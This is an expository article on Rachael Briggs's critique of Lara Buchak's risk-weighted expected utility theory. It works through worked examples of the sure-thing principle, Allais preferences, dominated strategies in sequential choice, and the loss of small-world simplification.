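# Briggs on the costs of abandoning the sure-thing principle

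## Risk-weighted expected utility and the sure-thing principle

"Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle" is a 2015 decision theory paper by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, about how a rational agent may respond to risk. Decision theory studies how an agent with given aims and beliefs should choose when the results are uncertain, and its standard rule is to maximize expected utility (EU). The agent scores each possible outcome by how much it matters to them (its utility), averages each act's scores using the probabilities as weights, and chooses the act with the highest average. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that this rule is too narrow, and that a rational agent may care more about how badly things could go than the average allows. Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility (REU) instead.

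Briggs's paper is a reply to chapter 6 of that book. There Buchak defends agents who follow the new rule against the old charge that a series of choices can leave them worse off, whatever happens, than some other course open to them would have. Briggs thinks the charge is right, at least for agents who plan ahead in one common way, and adds that these agents lose a useful method for reducing a large decision to a small one. Briggs presents both points as drawbacks to weigh against whatever the theory gains, not as refutations.

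### The two formulas

EU and REU are easiest to compare as sums of improvements over the worst case. Suppose an act has n possible outcomes, in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Let u(xᵢ) be the utility of an outcome, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then:

EU = u(x₁) + P₂·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + P₃·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + Pₙ·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The first term is what the agent gets at the very least. Every later term is a step up from one outcome to the next, and it counts in proportion to the chance of climbing at least that far. The total is the same as the ordinary probability-weighted average. Buchak's rule changes one thing:

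REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here r is the risk function, which turns probabilities into weights. It always increases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. An agent with r(p) = p simply maximizes EU, so EU is a special case of REU.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, considers a choice between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. The job has utility 4 for certain. The start-up fails with probability 0.2 (utility 1), does moderately well with probability 0.5 (utility 4), does very well with probability 0.29 (utility 6), and is a sensation with probability 0.01 (utility 7). Its expected utility is 1 + 0.8×3 + 0.3×2 + 0.01×1 = 4.01, slightly more than the job's. If r(p) = p², the weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.01 shrink to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, and the start-up's risk-weighted expected utility is 3.10, well below the job's 4.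 If r(p) = √p, the weights grow and the start-up's risk-weighted expected utility is 4.88.

The function p² is convex and lies below the line r(p) = p, so every uncertain improvement is weighted by less than its probability. A convex r therefore means risk avoidance, and a concave r, such as the square root, means risk seeking. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, reverses these labels, but the error is only in the wording, since the review later uses p² as the risk function of a cautious agent.

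A small bet illustrates how this affects an agent's behaviour. In a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed considers an agent who values every dollar equally, has r(p) = p², and stands to win or lose one dollar on a fair coin toss. The bet is worth −1 + 0.25×2 = −0.50, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents to get out of it. Adding 67 cents to the losing side would make the bet acceptable, but it would take two dollars on the winning side to have the same effect. An EU maximizer who values every dollar equally would not care which side the extra money went on.

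### Why Buchak wants a third ingredient

EU theorists can explain a cautious preference, such as preferring 50 dollars to a coin flip between nothing and 100, only by saying that the second 50 dollars adds less utility than the first. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people with this preference. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second 50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. EU theorists have to give the same explanation for both, and it looks wrong for Bob.

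It also leads to strange predictions. Buchak cites the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that an EU maximizer who would turn down a coin-flip between losing 100 dollars and gaining 110, whatever their wealth, must also turn down a coin-flip between losing 1,000 dollars and gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone would refuse every bet of the second kind. But this is evidence about how people actually choose, and a defender of EU can answer that people are irrational about small bets. So Buchak needs a further argument that Bob's attitude is reasonable.

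An agent has to settle how much each outcome matters and how likely each act is to bring it about. On Buchak's view, this leaves open how to pursue their aims as a whole, given that they can't expect to achieve all of them. Two people can agree on every utility and probability, while one prefers to make sure of something decent and the other prefers to keep a chance of something splendid. The risk function represents that difference. Buchak insists that it is neither a belief (Bob doesn't think the coin is against him) nor a desire for some further good called safety. EU theorists hold that r(p) = p is the only correct setting for everybody, but Buchak sees no more reason for that than for one correct utility function.

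Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that REU is formally identical to the "anticipated utility" that the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982 to describe behaviour. Buchak added the claim that agents who choose this way are rational.

### The principle and the Allais choices

The two theories differ over the sure-thing principle (STP), the axiom that a preference between two acts should depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Briggs illustrates it with a bushwalk. In a simple case of this kind, a walker is choosing between the ridge track and the river track for Saturday, but will stay at home if it rains. Under STP, the walker should choose the track that is better in dry weather. Whether a wet Saturday at home means a good film or a leaking roof should make no difference, because it would be the same whichever track the walker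 had chosen.

The statistician Leonard Savage made the sure-thing principle an axiom in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states it, an agent who prefers "f if E, and x otherwise" to "g if E, and x otherwise", where E is an event, must keep that preference whatever replaces x in both acts.

Many people violate the principle in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, one of which will be drawn, and its prizes are in units of utility. Briggs compares Eulalie, who maximizes EU, to Rhoda, who maximizes REU with r(p) = p².

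| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Eulalie's value | Rhoda's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| L2 | 0 | 2000 | 1000 | 1090 | 990.1 |
| L3 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 110 | 12.1 |
| L4 | 0 | 2000 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

L2 guarantees at least 0, with a 0.99 chance of at least 1000 and a 0.1 chance of a further 1000. Rhoda squares these probabilities, so her risk-weighted expected utility for L2 is 0.99²×1000 + 0.1²×1000 = 990.1. For L3 it is 0.11²×1000 = 12.1, and for L4 it is 0.1²×2000 = 20. Rhoda therefore prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, while Eulalie prefers L2 to L1 and L4 to L3.

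Let E be the event that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up. L1 and L2 both pay 1000 outside E. L3 and L4 are the same as L1 and L2 respectively, except that they pay 0 outside E. By the STP, anyone who prefers L1 to L2 must also prefer L3 to L4, but Rhoda prefers L1 to L2 without preferring L3 to L4.

Ticket 1 shows the cause. Moving from L1 to L2, or from L3 to L4, means giving up 1000 on that ticket in return for an extra 1000 on ten others. Eulalie counts this as a loss of 10 and a gain of 100 both times, so she comes out 90 ahead in each pair. Rhoda counts the gain as 10 both times. For her, moving from L1 to L2 brings a loss of 19.9, because giving up the 1000 on ticket 1 lowers the chance of getting at least 1000 from certainty to 0.99. Moving from L3 to L4 brings a loss of only 2.1, because it lowers that chance from 0.11 to 0.10. Her loss on the same ticket is therefore more than nine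 times as large when it removes a guarantee of at least 1000.

No other choice of utilities would make Rhoda's preferences consistent with EU. Let b, m and g be the utilities of the bad, middling and good prizes. An EU maximizer prefers L1 to L2 only if 0.11m > 0.10g + 0.01b, and prefers L4 to L3 only if 0.11m < 0.10g + 0.01b.

Yet most people, offered the choices in millions of dollars, side with Rhoda, and Buchak uses an imaginary chooser called Maurice to show why this isn't foolish. L3 and L4 could both leave him with nothing, and the odds of winning are almost the same, so he chooses the larger prize. Between L1 and L2, he can have a good result for certain, and the chance of a bigger one doesn't make up for the risk of getting nothing. Some EU theorists would save their theory by redescribing the outcomes, so that getting nothing and regretting having turned down a sure thing counts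 as worse than just getting nothing. Buchak rejects this move too, and takes the preferences at face value.

An agent who breaks the STP can even reject an act that looks better both if E is true and if E is false. Briggs's example is a pledge to volunteer at an animal shelter. There is an 89% chance that the shelter never calls, in which case the pledge still brings it a donation (utility 1). There is a 10% chance of a wonderful day there (utility 10) and a 1% chance of a bite (utility −10). Not pledging has utility 0. Briggs says that an agent with r(p) = p² will find the pledge too risky overall, but not once the shelter has called. This is a mistake, because with those numbers the pledge is worth about 0.87 and the agent should make it. The example works if the donation is worth 0.1 and the bite −20. The pledge is then worth about −0.2 overall, but 0.1 if the shelter doesn't call and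 about 4.8 if it does. The sequential problems in Briggs's paper depend on reversals of this kind.

Ahmed finds such preferences very hard to accept, because someone who prefers lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y should surely also prefer "X if heads, Z if tails" to "Y if heads, Z if tails". REU theory allows a rational agent to prefer the opposite. Buchak accepts dominance only for single states: if one act is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some, the agent should prefer it. Events such as "the shelter calls" group together states in which different acts do better, and Buchak holds that how two acts compare given such an event does not determine how they compare overall. Appealing to intuition doesn't help much, because the dispute is about whether the value of a part depends on the rest of the gamble. An argument from what happens to Rhoda when she acts on her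 preferences is more likely to persuade someone who doesn't already accept the STP.

### Strategies and ways of choosing

In a single choice, Rhoda will never pick an act when another available act is better in every state. As Easwaran explains, a strictly increasing r gives every possible outcome some positive weight, so improving an act in any state with positive probability raises its REU. Only a series of choices could leave her worse off in every state than she needed to be.

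A strategy is a plan for what to choose at every point in a sequence of decisions. It is dominated if some available alternative gives a better outcome in every state. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, illustrates why the alternative must be available. Buying baseball tickets with a dollar-off coupon dominates buying them without one, wherever one sits, but someone who has no coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price.

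Whether an agent ends up with a dominated strategy depends on how the agent deals with later choices, especially those the agent now hopes not to make. Ahmed retells an example from Buchak's book in which Charlie is deciding whether to have a glass of wine. Charlie prefers one glass to none, and none to two, but after one glass Charlie will want a second.

- A naive chooser takes the first step of whichever strategy now looks best, without predicting later choices. Charlie pours a glass, meaning to stop there, and drinks two.
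- A sophisticated chooser predicts the later choices by reasoning backwards from the end, and chooses now in the light of them. Charlie sees that one glass will lead to two, and has none.
- A resolute chooser picks the best strategy at the start and keeps to it, even if later preferences oppose it. Charlie has one glass and puts the bottle away.

Resolute choice gives Charlie the best evening, but it doesn't obviously make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) raises the question of what it could mean to choose against one's preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. If keeping to plans matters to Charlie, Charlie's preferences when offered the second glass should already reflect that.

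Charlie gets into trouble because wine changes which outcome Charlie wants. Rhoda always prefers 2000 to 1000 and 1000 to 0, but her preferences between gambles can still reverse when she learns something about which ticket has come up. Buchak agrees that Rhoda would be irrational as a naive chooser, but defends her as either a sophisticated or a resolute one. Briggs argues against the sophisticated chooser.

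## How a risk-weighted agent ends up with a dominated strategy

Briggs calls the argument against Rhoda the Diachronic Challenge ("diachronic" because it concerns choices at different times). It has two premises, which Buchak restates roughly as follows:

1. REU theory sometimes permits an agent to choose a strategy when another available strategy dominates it.
2. Choosing such a strategy is irrational.

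If both premises are true, REU theory permits irrational choices. Two decision problems built on the Allais acts L1 and L2 support the first premise. Briggs (2014) gives the payoffs for both problems in *Risk*, a set of lecture slides.

### Paying to change one's mind

In Problem 1, Rhoda first chooses between L1 and a sweetened L2, which pays one more unit of utility than L2 on every ticket. If she takes L1 and the ticket is numbered 1 to 11, she learns this and may switch to the plain L2. This gives her three strategies.

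| Strategy | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Rhoda's value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take L1 and keep it | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Take sweetened L2 | 1 | 2001 | 1001 | 991.1 |
| Take L1, switch on hearing 1–11 | 0 | 2000 | 1000 | 990.1 |

The third strategy yields 1 util less than the second on every ticket, so nobody comparing them in the table would choose it. But suppose Rhoda has taken L1 and learns that the ticket is numbered 1 to 11. Keeping L1 is still worth 1000 to her. Switching now gives her a 10/11 chance of 2000, which is worth (10/11)² × 2000 = 1652.9 to her, so she switches.

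The news changes her mind because it raises the weight of the gain much more than the weight of the loss. At the start, as in the Allais choices, the gain on tickets 2 to 11 had a weight of 0.01 and the loss on ticket 1 had a weight of 0.0199. After the news, the gain has a weight of 0.826, about 83 times as large, and the loss has a weight of 0.174, less than nine times as large.

Only naive Rhoda ends up with a dominated strategy. She takes L1 because keeping it is the best strategy in the table, but doesn't ask whether she will keep it. She therefore carries out the third strategy, which the second dominates. Sophisticated Rhoda foresees that she would switch, so she values taking L1 at 990.1 and takes sweetened L2 instead. She would have preferred to take L1 and keep it, but no strategy in the table beats sweetened L2 on every ticket. Resolute Rhoda takes L1 and keeps it.

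### Paying to stay ignorant

Problem 2 poses a greater difficulty for Buchak's theory. Rhoda will choose between L1 and L2, but first she decides whether to find out if the ticket's number is from 1 to 11. If she finds out, she gets a bonus of 1 util, whatever she learns and whichever option she then chooses. If she declines, she chooses without knowing and gets no bonus.

Sophisticated Rhoda reasons backward from her final choice. If the ticket is numbered 12 to 100, both acts pay 1001 with the bonus, so her choice makes no difference. If it is numbered 1 to 11, L2 with the bonus is worth 1653.9 to her and L1 with the bonus is worth 1001, so she will choose L2. Taking the news therefore amounts to taking L2 with the bonus, which is worth 991.1 to her now. Since L1 without the news is worth 1000, she declines the news, takes L1 and gets 1000 for certain. She would have got 1001 for certain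 by taking the news and then choosing L1.

With a bonus of s utils, the news is worth 990.1 + s to her, so she will turn down any bonus below 9.9. If offered 9 utils, she ends up with 1000 when she could have had 1009 whichever ticket came up. Without a bonus, she would give up as much as 9.9 utils to avoid hearing the news.

The other two choosers avoid a dominated strategy. Naive Rhoda takes the news, meaning to choose L1, and then chooses L2 if she hears 1–11. She didn't plan this, but no available strategy pays more on every ticket. Resolute Rhoda takes the news, sticks to L1 and collects 1001. According to Briggs, Buchak's book emphasizes that the two problems rely on incompatible ways of choosing. This is a fair complaint against anyone who uses both problems on the same agent. But if sophisticated choice is the right method, Problem 2 alone is enough to lead the agent to a dominated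 strategy.

On hearing 1–11, Eulalie values L2 with the bonus at 1819.2 and L1 with the bonus at 1001. She already preferred L2 before the news, so she has no reason to avoid it and takes the bonus. Briggs describes her preference as reversing on this news too, which must be a slip.

Eulalie won't always end up richer than Rhoda, however. They have the same utilities and probabilities, but on ticket 1 Eulalie gets 1 util while Rhoda gets 1000. In Ahmed's version of the problem, a character called Bob pays a dollar to avoid the news. Ahmed claims that such an agent certainly does worse than any EU maximizer with the same utilities and probabilities, which is too strong. The complaint against Rhoda has to be that she does worse than she herself could have done.

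The result does not depend on Allais's numbers either. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove that a sophisticated chooser will pay to avoid learning whether E is true if she now prefers X to Y but foresees preferring Y to X both on learning E and on learning not-E. Their target is a dislike of unknown probabilities, but this part of the proof does not assume that dislike. Rhoda meets the condition, with L1 as X and sweetened L2 as Y. She now values them at 1000 and 991.1. On hearing 1–11 she would value them at 1000 and 1653.9, and on hearing 12–100 at 1000 and 1001.

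Suppose the agent holds X minus a small charge. They can pay a second small charge to keep it without learning whether E is true, or they can learn whether E is true and then choose between keeping it and switching to Y. They know they would choose Y whatever they learned, but they now prefer X minus both charges to Y. So they pay the second charge, though they would have kept X minus only the first if they had refused every offer. The proof assumes only that the agent expects to choose rationally at points they can reach by rational choices. It therefore avoids a standard objection to backward reasoning, that someone who has just chosen irrationally may well do so again.

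Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gets a similar loss from the Allais preferences without selling any news. With Rhoda's values, the example could start with a gamble on a fair coin that gives her L3 if it lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, she will be able to pay 2 utils to trade L3 for L4, or L2 for L1. She knows she would accept either trade, since after the fee 18 beats 12.1 and 998 beats 990.1. But a coin toss between L4 and L1 offers exactly the same prizes, with the same probabilities, as one between L3 and L2, so the plan to trade would only lose her 2 utils. She therefore pays 1 util beforehand to cancel the offers, although she would have lost nothing by refusing both to cancel and to trade.

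### Is the better strategy available?

Buchak accepts that sophisticated Rhoda ends up with 1000, but denies that 1001 was ever available to her. When Rhoda decides about the news, she can't also settle what she will choose after hearing it. Later she can choose L1 with the bonus, but only if she has already taken the news. She can't choose the whole strategy at any single time. This defence wouldn't work for naive Rhoda in Problem 1, because she could have had sweetened L2 by making one choice at the start.

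Briggs replies that Rhoda can perform both steps, taking the news and then choosing L1. In a passage that Buchak quotes, Briggs holds that this is enough to make the strategy available, although Rhoda can't choose the whole of it at any single moment. Similarly, people can cook dinner even though nobody can do it in an instant. The comparison helps Briggs less than it seems to, because someone who decides to cook dinner usually goes on to cook it. Rhoda can decide to take the news and then choose L1, but if she is a sophisticated chooser, she knows that she won't choose L1 once she hears 1–11.

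Ahmed thinks this confuses what Rhoda won't do with what she can't do. Predicting that she will choose L2 over L1 means predicting a choice between two available acts. On Ahmed's account, an available act is roughly one the agent would have performed if they had wanted to. Each of Rhoda's steps meets that condition, but it is less clear that the whole strategy does. At the start, Rhoda wants L1 with the bonus more than anything else on offer, but she doesn't get it, because she would have to still want it after the news.

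Buchak also argues that sophisticated choosers need the narrow notion of availability anyway. Charlie would have one glass of wine if he made a single choice, but sophisticated Charlie, choosing glass by glass, has none. The same three outcomes are logically possible in both cases, and Buchak thinks that only a difference in what is really available could justify choosing differently. Ahmed explains the different choices more simply. At one point in the glass-by-glass problem, Charlie prefers two glasses to one, and the single choice has no such point. A sophisticated chooser can accept this and still hold that one glass was available throughout. Rhoda's loss then looks much like what Charlie loses through weak will.

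In the 2015 reply to Briggs, Buchak bases the defence on the time-slice view of agents, which treats a person as a series of momentary selves that each make their own decisions. My present self can influence my later selves only in the ways it can influence other people, such as by offering rewards or removing options, but it can't choose for them. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* makes the matching claim that every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how someone is at one time. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, had already argued that rationality evaluates decisions rather than ordinary bodily actions, and used this against money-pump arguments, which try to show that an agent is irrational because they can lose money through a series of trades.

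Sophisticated choice suits this view because it treats later choices as facts to predict. If an agent is instead one thing that lasts through time, Buchak sees little reason for the agent to treat their future choices as already settled, and thinks they should choose a whole strategy and keep to it. Buchak sees no reason to combine sophisticated choice with Briggs's generous notion of availability.

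To illustrate the time-slice view, Buchak divides Rhoda into two players. The first decides whether to take the news, and the second chooses after hearing it. If the ticket is numbered 1 to 11, the two players value the main results as follows.

| Result | Value to the first Rhoda, before the news | Value to the second Rhoda, who knows it is 1–11 |
|---|---|---|
| News, then L1 with the bonus | 1001 | 1001 |
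| News, then L2 with the bonus | 991.1 | 1653.9 |
| No news, then L1 | 1000 | 1000 |

The second Rhoda would choose L2, so the first declines the news. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only her own choice, though both would prefer the top row to the bottom one. On the standard view in game theory, the result is unfortunate but neither player is irrational, since each does the best she can given what the other will do. Some theorists disagree and say the players should settle on a joint plan. If so, the two Rhodas should too, which makes Rhoda a resolute chooser, and she gets her 1001.

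Gustafsson objects to a similar defence by Hedden, which compares money pumps to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. That game needs players who want different things. The successive selves of someone with constant preferences want the same things, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate. This objection applies only partly to Rhoda. Her two selves agree about every prize and have the same risk function, but they disagree about which act to choose after the news, and the second gains by departing from the first one's plan. An EU theorist will answer that this disagreement is what is wrong with Rhoda, since news about the tickets could never make Eulalie's earlier and later selves disagree in this way.

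I think Buchak is right about availability if the time-slice view is right, because no single self can then choose what Briggs calls a strategy that someone can carry out step by step. But the view is a large commitment to accept just to defend a decision rule. Two strangers who miss the top row can each blame the other, whereas Rhoda is one person who knew the whole problem from the start and ended up with 1000 when she could have had 1001. Buchak allows that anyone who sees more unity within a person than between people may do better to defend Rhoda as a resolute chooser.

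### Is a dominated choice irrational?

Briggs reads Buchak's book as also challenging the second premise, by explaining why avoiding the news could make sense. Suppose the winning ticket is number 1. The news that it is one of 1 to 11 is true, but it raises Rhoda's probability for tickets 2 to 11 from 0.10 to 0.91, and leads her to choose L2 and get 1 util. Beforehand, she doesn't think the news is worth that risk, but once she has heard it, L2 is the right choice on her evidence. In a passage that Ahmed quotes, Buchak holds that there is "no fact of the matter about which perspective is better", apart from how things actually are.

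Ahmed rightly finds this very strange. Rhoda knows in advance that she will be glad of the news whatever it is. If the ticket is numbered 12 to 100, she will have 1001 instead of 1000, and if it is numbered 1 to 11, she will have an act that she then values at 1653.9. How can learning which of these is true change her mind about whether it was worth learning? Buchak is right that the news could lead Rhoda to a bad result. But Rhoda could also hear it, ignore it and keep the bonus, so she is really guarding against her own later choice, which she will think correct when she makes it.

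Briggs gives two arguments that choosing a dominated strategy is irrational, however well one can explain the choice. The internal argument is that Rhoda chooses something worse by her own standards, since she prefers 1001 to 1000 at every point. The external argument is that the purpose of choosing is to get good consequences, and she passes up a strategy whose consequences are better on every ticket. Neither argument assumes EU theory. Neither sum involves any risk, so Rhoda's attitude to risk doesn't affect her preference between them.

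Buchak agrees with both arguments. Choosing a dominated strategy when the better one is available is irrational, but Buchak denies that it is irrational to have preferences that call for sophisticated or resolute choice. To condemn the preferences themselves, Briggs would have to show that having them amounts to preferring something worse or frustrates the aim of preferring what has the best consequences. Buchak thinks this would follow only if Rhoda's preferences between strategies depended partly on what she would do as a naive chooser, and there is no reason to think they do.

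So Briggs is right about the second premise, and Buchak is right that the preferences alone don't make Rhoda end up with a dominated strategy. Resolute Rhoda starts with the same preferences and gets 1001. But this doesn't help the sophisticated chooser, who has already planned ahead as carefully as that way of choosing allows and still ends up with 1000. Buchak accepts that anyone who endorses sophisticated choice and thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated strategy over time must reject REU theory. Buchak doubts that the two views belong together, but Ahmed tries to hold both by using a compatibilist notion of availability.

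## Why parts of a gamble have no fixed value

Rhoda can avoid the dominated strategy by choosing resolutely, but she still faces the second cost Briggs describes, which arises even in a single decision. A sub-act is the part of an act that concerns only the states in some event, such as what sweetened L2 pays if the ticket is numbered 1 to 11. Eulalie can value a sub-act on its own, but for Rhoda its value depends on what the rest of the act offers.

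### One sub-act, several values

A sub-act's certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that could replace it without changing the value of the whole act. On tickets 1 to 11, sweetened L2 offers prizes of 1 and 2001. Once Rhoda has heard the news, this sub-act's certainty equivalent is 1653.9, as in Problem 2.

Before the news, when the other tickets could still pay her 1001, the whole act is worth 991.1 to her. The certainty equivalent is then the amount o that keeps this total the same when it replaces both prizes on tickets 1 to 11:

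o + 0.89² × (1001 − o) = 991.1

The solution is o = 953.4. Eulalie's certainty equivalent is 1819.2 both times.

L1 pays 1000 on the same eleven tickets, which is between Rhoda's two figures. Beforehand, sweetened L2 is worth the equivalent of 46.6 less than L1 on those tickets, and the one extra util on the other 89 doesn't make up for it. After the news, it is worth 653.9 more than L1, so her preference reverses. Briggs's paper gives the two values as 991.1 and 979, but these don't follow from the REU formula. Both are below 1000, so they wouldn't explain the reversal.

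The value can also change without any new information. In the table below, the prizes on tickets 1 to 11 stay at 1 and 2001, and only the prizes on the other tickets vary.

| Prize on tickets 12–100 | Rhoda's certainty equivalent for tickets 1–11 | Eulalie's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1653.9 | 1819.2 |
| 1001 | 953.4 | 1819.2 |
| 3000 | 1809.6 | 1819.2 |

With r(p) = p², REU is what an agent would get on average if the lottery ran twice and only the worse prize counted. This is because, if p is the chance of winning at least a certain amount in one draw, p² is the chance of winning at least that amount in both. When the other tickets pay 1001, the prize of 2001 counts only if both draws land on tickets 2 to 11, which has a chance of 0.01. When the other tickets pay 3000, the 2001 also counts if one draw pays 2001 and the other pays 3000, which raises its chance of counting to 0.188. The same ten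 tickets therefore matter far more to Rhoda in the second case, even though their prize and their probability are the same.

Briggs complains that this will make it harder for Rhoda to make decisions, not that it is inconsistent in itself. Buchak replies that a charge of inconsistency would beg the question. On REU theory, outcomes and whole acts have fixed values, but what a part contributes depends on the shape of the gamble it belongs to.

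### Shrinking a large decision

In decision theory, the grand world is a description of a decision that separates every possibility the agent cares about, while a small world lumps some of those possibilities together. Nobody can list everything that might follow from taking a job, so people work with small worlds. In Briggs's example, an agent can buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain the additive E212. Not buying has utility 0. The weights in Briggs's paper contain slips, so the figures here are based on a 0.4 chance of a curse, an independent 0.4 chance of a topping, and an even chance that any topping contains E212.

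| State | Probability | Utility of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Cursed, topping with E212 | 0.08 | −50 |
| Cursed, topping without E212 | 0.08 | −30 |
| Cursed, no topping | 0.24 | −45 |
| Not cursed, topping with E212 | 0.12 | 10 |
| Not cursed, topping without E212 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Not cursed, no topping | 0.36 | 15 |

Eulalie can reduce the six states to two. A cursed yogurt is worth −43 to her on average, and an uncursed one is worth 17. Buying is therefore worth 0.4 × (−43) + 0.6 × 17 = −7, the same value she would calculate from all six states. If she later learns more about the toppings on uncursed yogurts, she only has to revise the 17.

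Buying is worth −23.06 to Rhoda. Suppose she copies Eulalie's method and applies her own rule to each group as if it were a separate gamble. She gets −46.2 for a cursed yogurt and 13.8 for an uncursed one. Combining these by the REU formula gives −46.2 + 0.36 × 60 = −24.6, which is too low. She should not buy on either total. But if she already had the yogurt and could give up 24 utils to be rid of it, she should do so according to the shortcut but not according to the full calculation.

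### Groups that keep their value

Buchak answers that Rhoda can still simplify if she groups the states in the right way. An event is contiguous for a given act if it contains every state whose outcome lies strictly between the event's worst and best outcomes. The cursed states run from −50 to −30 and the uncursed ones from 10 to 30, with no overlap, so both groups are contiguous. The states with a topping are not contiguous, because their outcomes run from −50 to 30 and both outcomes without a topping, −45 and 15, fall inside that range.

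Easwaran writes REU as a weighted sum of utilities. The weight of an outcome is r of the probability of doing at least that well, minus r of the probability of doing better. If no outcome outside a group ranks between the group's members, their weights depend only on the probabilities within the group and the total probability of the better outcomes outside it. Rhoda's cursed outcomes have a combined weight of 0.64 and a certainty equivalent of −43.8, while the uncursed ones have a combined weight of 0.36 and a certainty equivalent of 13.8. Multiplying each certainty equivalent by its weight and adding the results gives −23.06, the correct total.

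Now suppose an uncursed yogurt without a topping is worth 40 instead of 15. The certainty equivalent of the cursed group is still −43.8, but that of getting a topping rises from −13.4 to −10.5, although the toppings are no better than before. Eulalie's figure for the topping group is −4 in both cases.

Buchak's correction rests on a property shared by the rank-dependent theories, the family that includes REU. Chew and Wakker (1996), in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle*, identified this property: the theories keep the STP for acts that rank the states in the same order. Wakker (1996), in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, showed that the difference between this restricted principle and the full one is exactly what separates EU from the rank-dependent theories. The restricted principle covers replacing a contiguous group with its certainty equivalent,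 because the replacement doesn't change the ranking.

Buchak thinks the remaining limitation may even be to Rhoda's credit. Whether the yogurt is cursed ought to matter more to a buyer than whether it has a topping, and the division that works for Rhoda puts the curse first. This is a fair point about the yogurt, but it doesn't help with the Allais case. Sweetened L2 pays 1 or 2001 on tickets 1 to 11, and the remaining tickets pay 1001, which lies between those amounts. Tickets 1 to 11 therefore aren't a contiguous event, so Briggs's original example still holds despite the correction.

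Contiguity is also relative to an act. The same eleven tickets form a contiguous event for L1, L3 and L4, but not for L2. Rhoda has to check every option before she lumps any states together, which uses up some of the effort she hoped to save. Sometimes the check is easy, since she may know that any cursed yogurt is worse than any uncursed one without knowing much else about either.

Buchak's condition must also require that a group keep its place in the ranking. If uncursed yogurts became worse than all the cursed ones, both groups would still be contiguous, but the certainty equivalent of the cursed group would fall from −43.8 to −46.2. Likewise, the first and last rows of the lottery table differ because tickets 1 to 11, though contiguous in both, are the best tickets in one and the worst in the other.

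Even a contiguous group's certainty equivalent can change when Rhoda learns that the event has happened. Suppose she has bought the yogurt, and the shop will exchange a cursed one for something worth −45. Before she learns whether hers is cursed, she would rather keep a cursed yogurt, because its certainty equivalent is −43.8. Once she knows it is cursed, its certainty equivalent falls to −46.2 and she would exchange it. As a sophisticated chooser, she foresees this and would give up as much as 0.77 utils to avoid learning whether the yogurt is cursed. Contiguity therefore answers part of Briggs's second objection but none of the first.

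### How far the cost extends

Decision analysts had met a version of this problem two decades before Briggs. They often draw a decision as a tree and simplify it from the far end by replacing each uncertain branch with its certainty equivalent, a method called folding back. *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (Sarin and Wakker, 1994) uses the example of an ice-cream seller whose profits depend on the weather and the size of the crowd. The analyst can draw either the weather or the crowd first, and the order seems to be only a matter of presentation. Sarin and Wakker proved that anyone who can fold back the tree in either order, whatever the profits, must obey the STP. (They assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that a higher profit is always better.) Someone who can fold back in only one order need not obey it. In the yogurt example, Rhoda can fold back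 the tree if the curse is drawn first, but not if the topping is.

An event divides an act's outcomes into those inside it and those outside it. For each part, there may be a sure amount that the agent values the same as that part's outcomes when the other part pays 0. The two amounts are conditional equivalents if, put together, they also match the whole act. Berton, Doldi and Maggis (2024) proved in *On conditioning and consistency for nonlinear functionals* that conditional equivalents exist for every act and every event if and only if the agent obeys the STP.

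The theorem requires the agent to have complete and transitive preferences over all acts with bounded numerical outcomes. Raising a sure outcome on any event that matters to the agent must improve the act. Preferences must also be continuous: if a bounded series of acts approaches some act state by state, any act better than that act must eventually be better than the members of the series, and any act worse than it must eventually be worse than them. Rhoda meets all these conditions when the outcomes are in utils, so there must be some event for which she has no conditional equivalents. One such event is that the ticket drawn is between 1 and 11. With 0 on the other tickets, 1653.9 is the only sure outcome that matches her prizes on tickets 1 to 11. But with 1001 on the other tickets, putting 1653.9 on tickets 1 to 11 gives an act worth 1008.9 to her, while sweetened L2 is worth 991.1.

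Under the same conditions, any rule that breaks the STP, not just REU, will leave some event that the agent can't summarize in this way, so the problem doesn't depend on Briggs's choice of numbers. If at least three separate events matter to the agent, obeying the STP means maximizing a form of expected utility, but not necessarily plain EU, because the worth of an outcome may vary with the state. Berton and colleagues also suggest that their findings could count against the STP, as a sign that it demands too much of decisions over time.

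### Where the simplifying has to stop

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) treats this loss as a merit. Rhoda needs to know more facts than Eulalie before she decides, and Buchak thinks this is right, because the spread of final outcomes is what ultimately matters. This position is consistent for an agent with unlimited time, but it raises the question of which outcomes are final.

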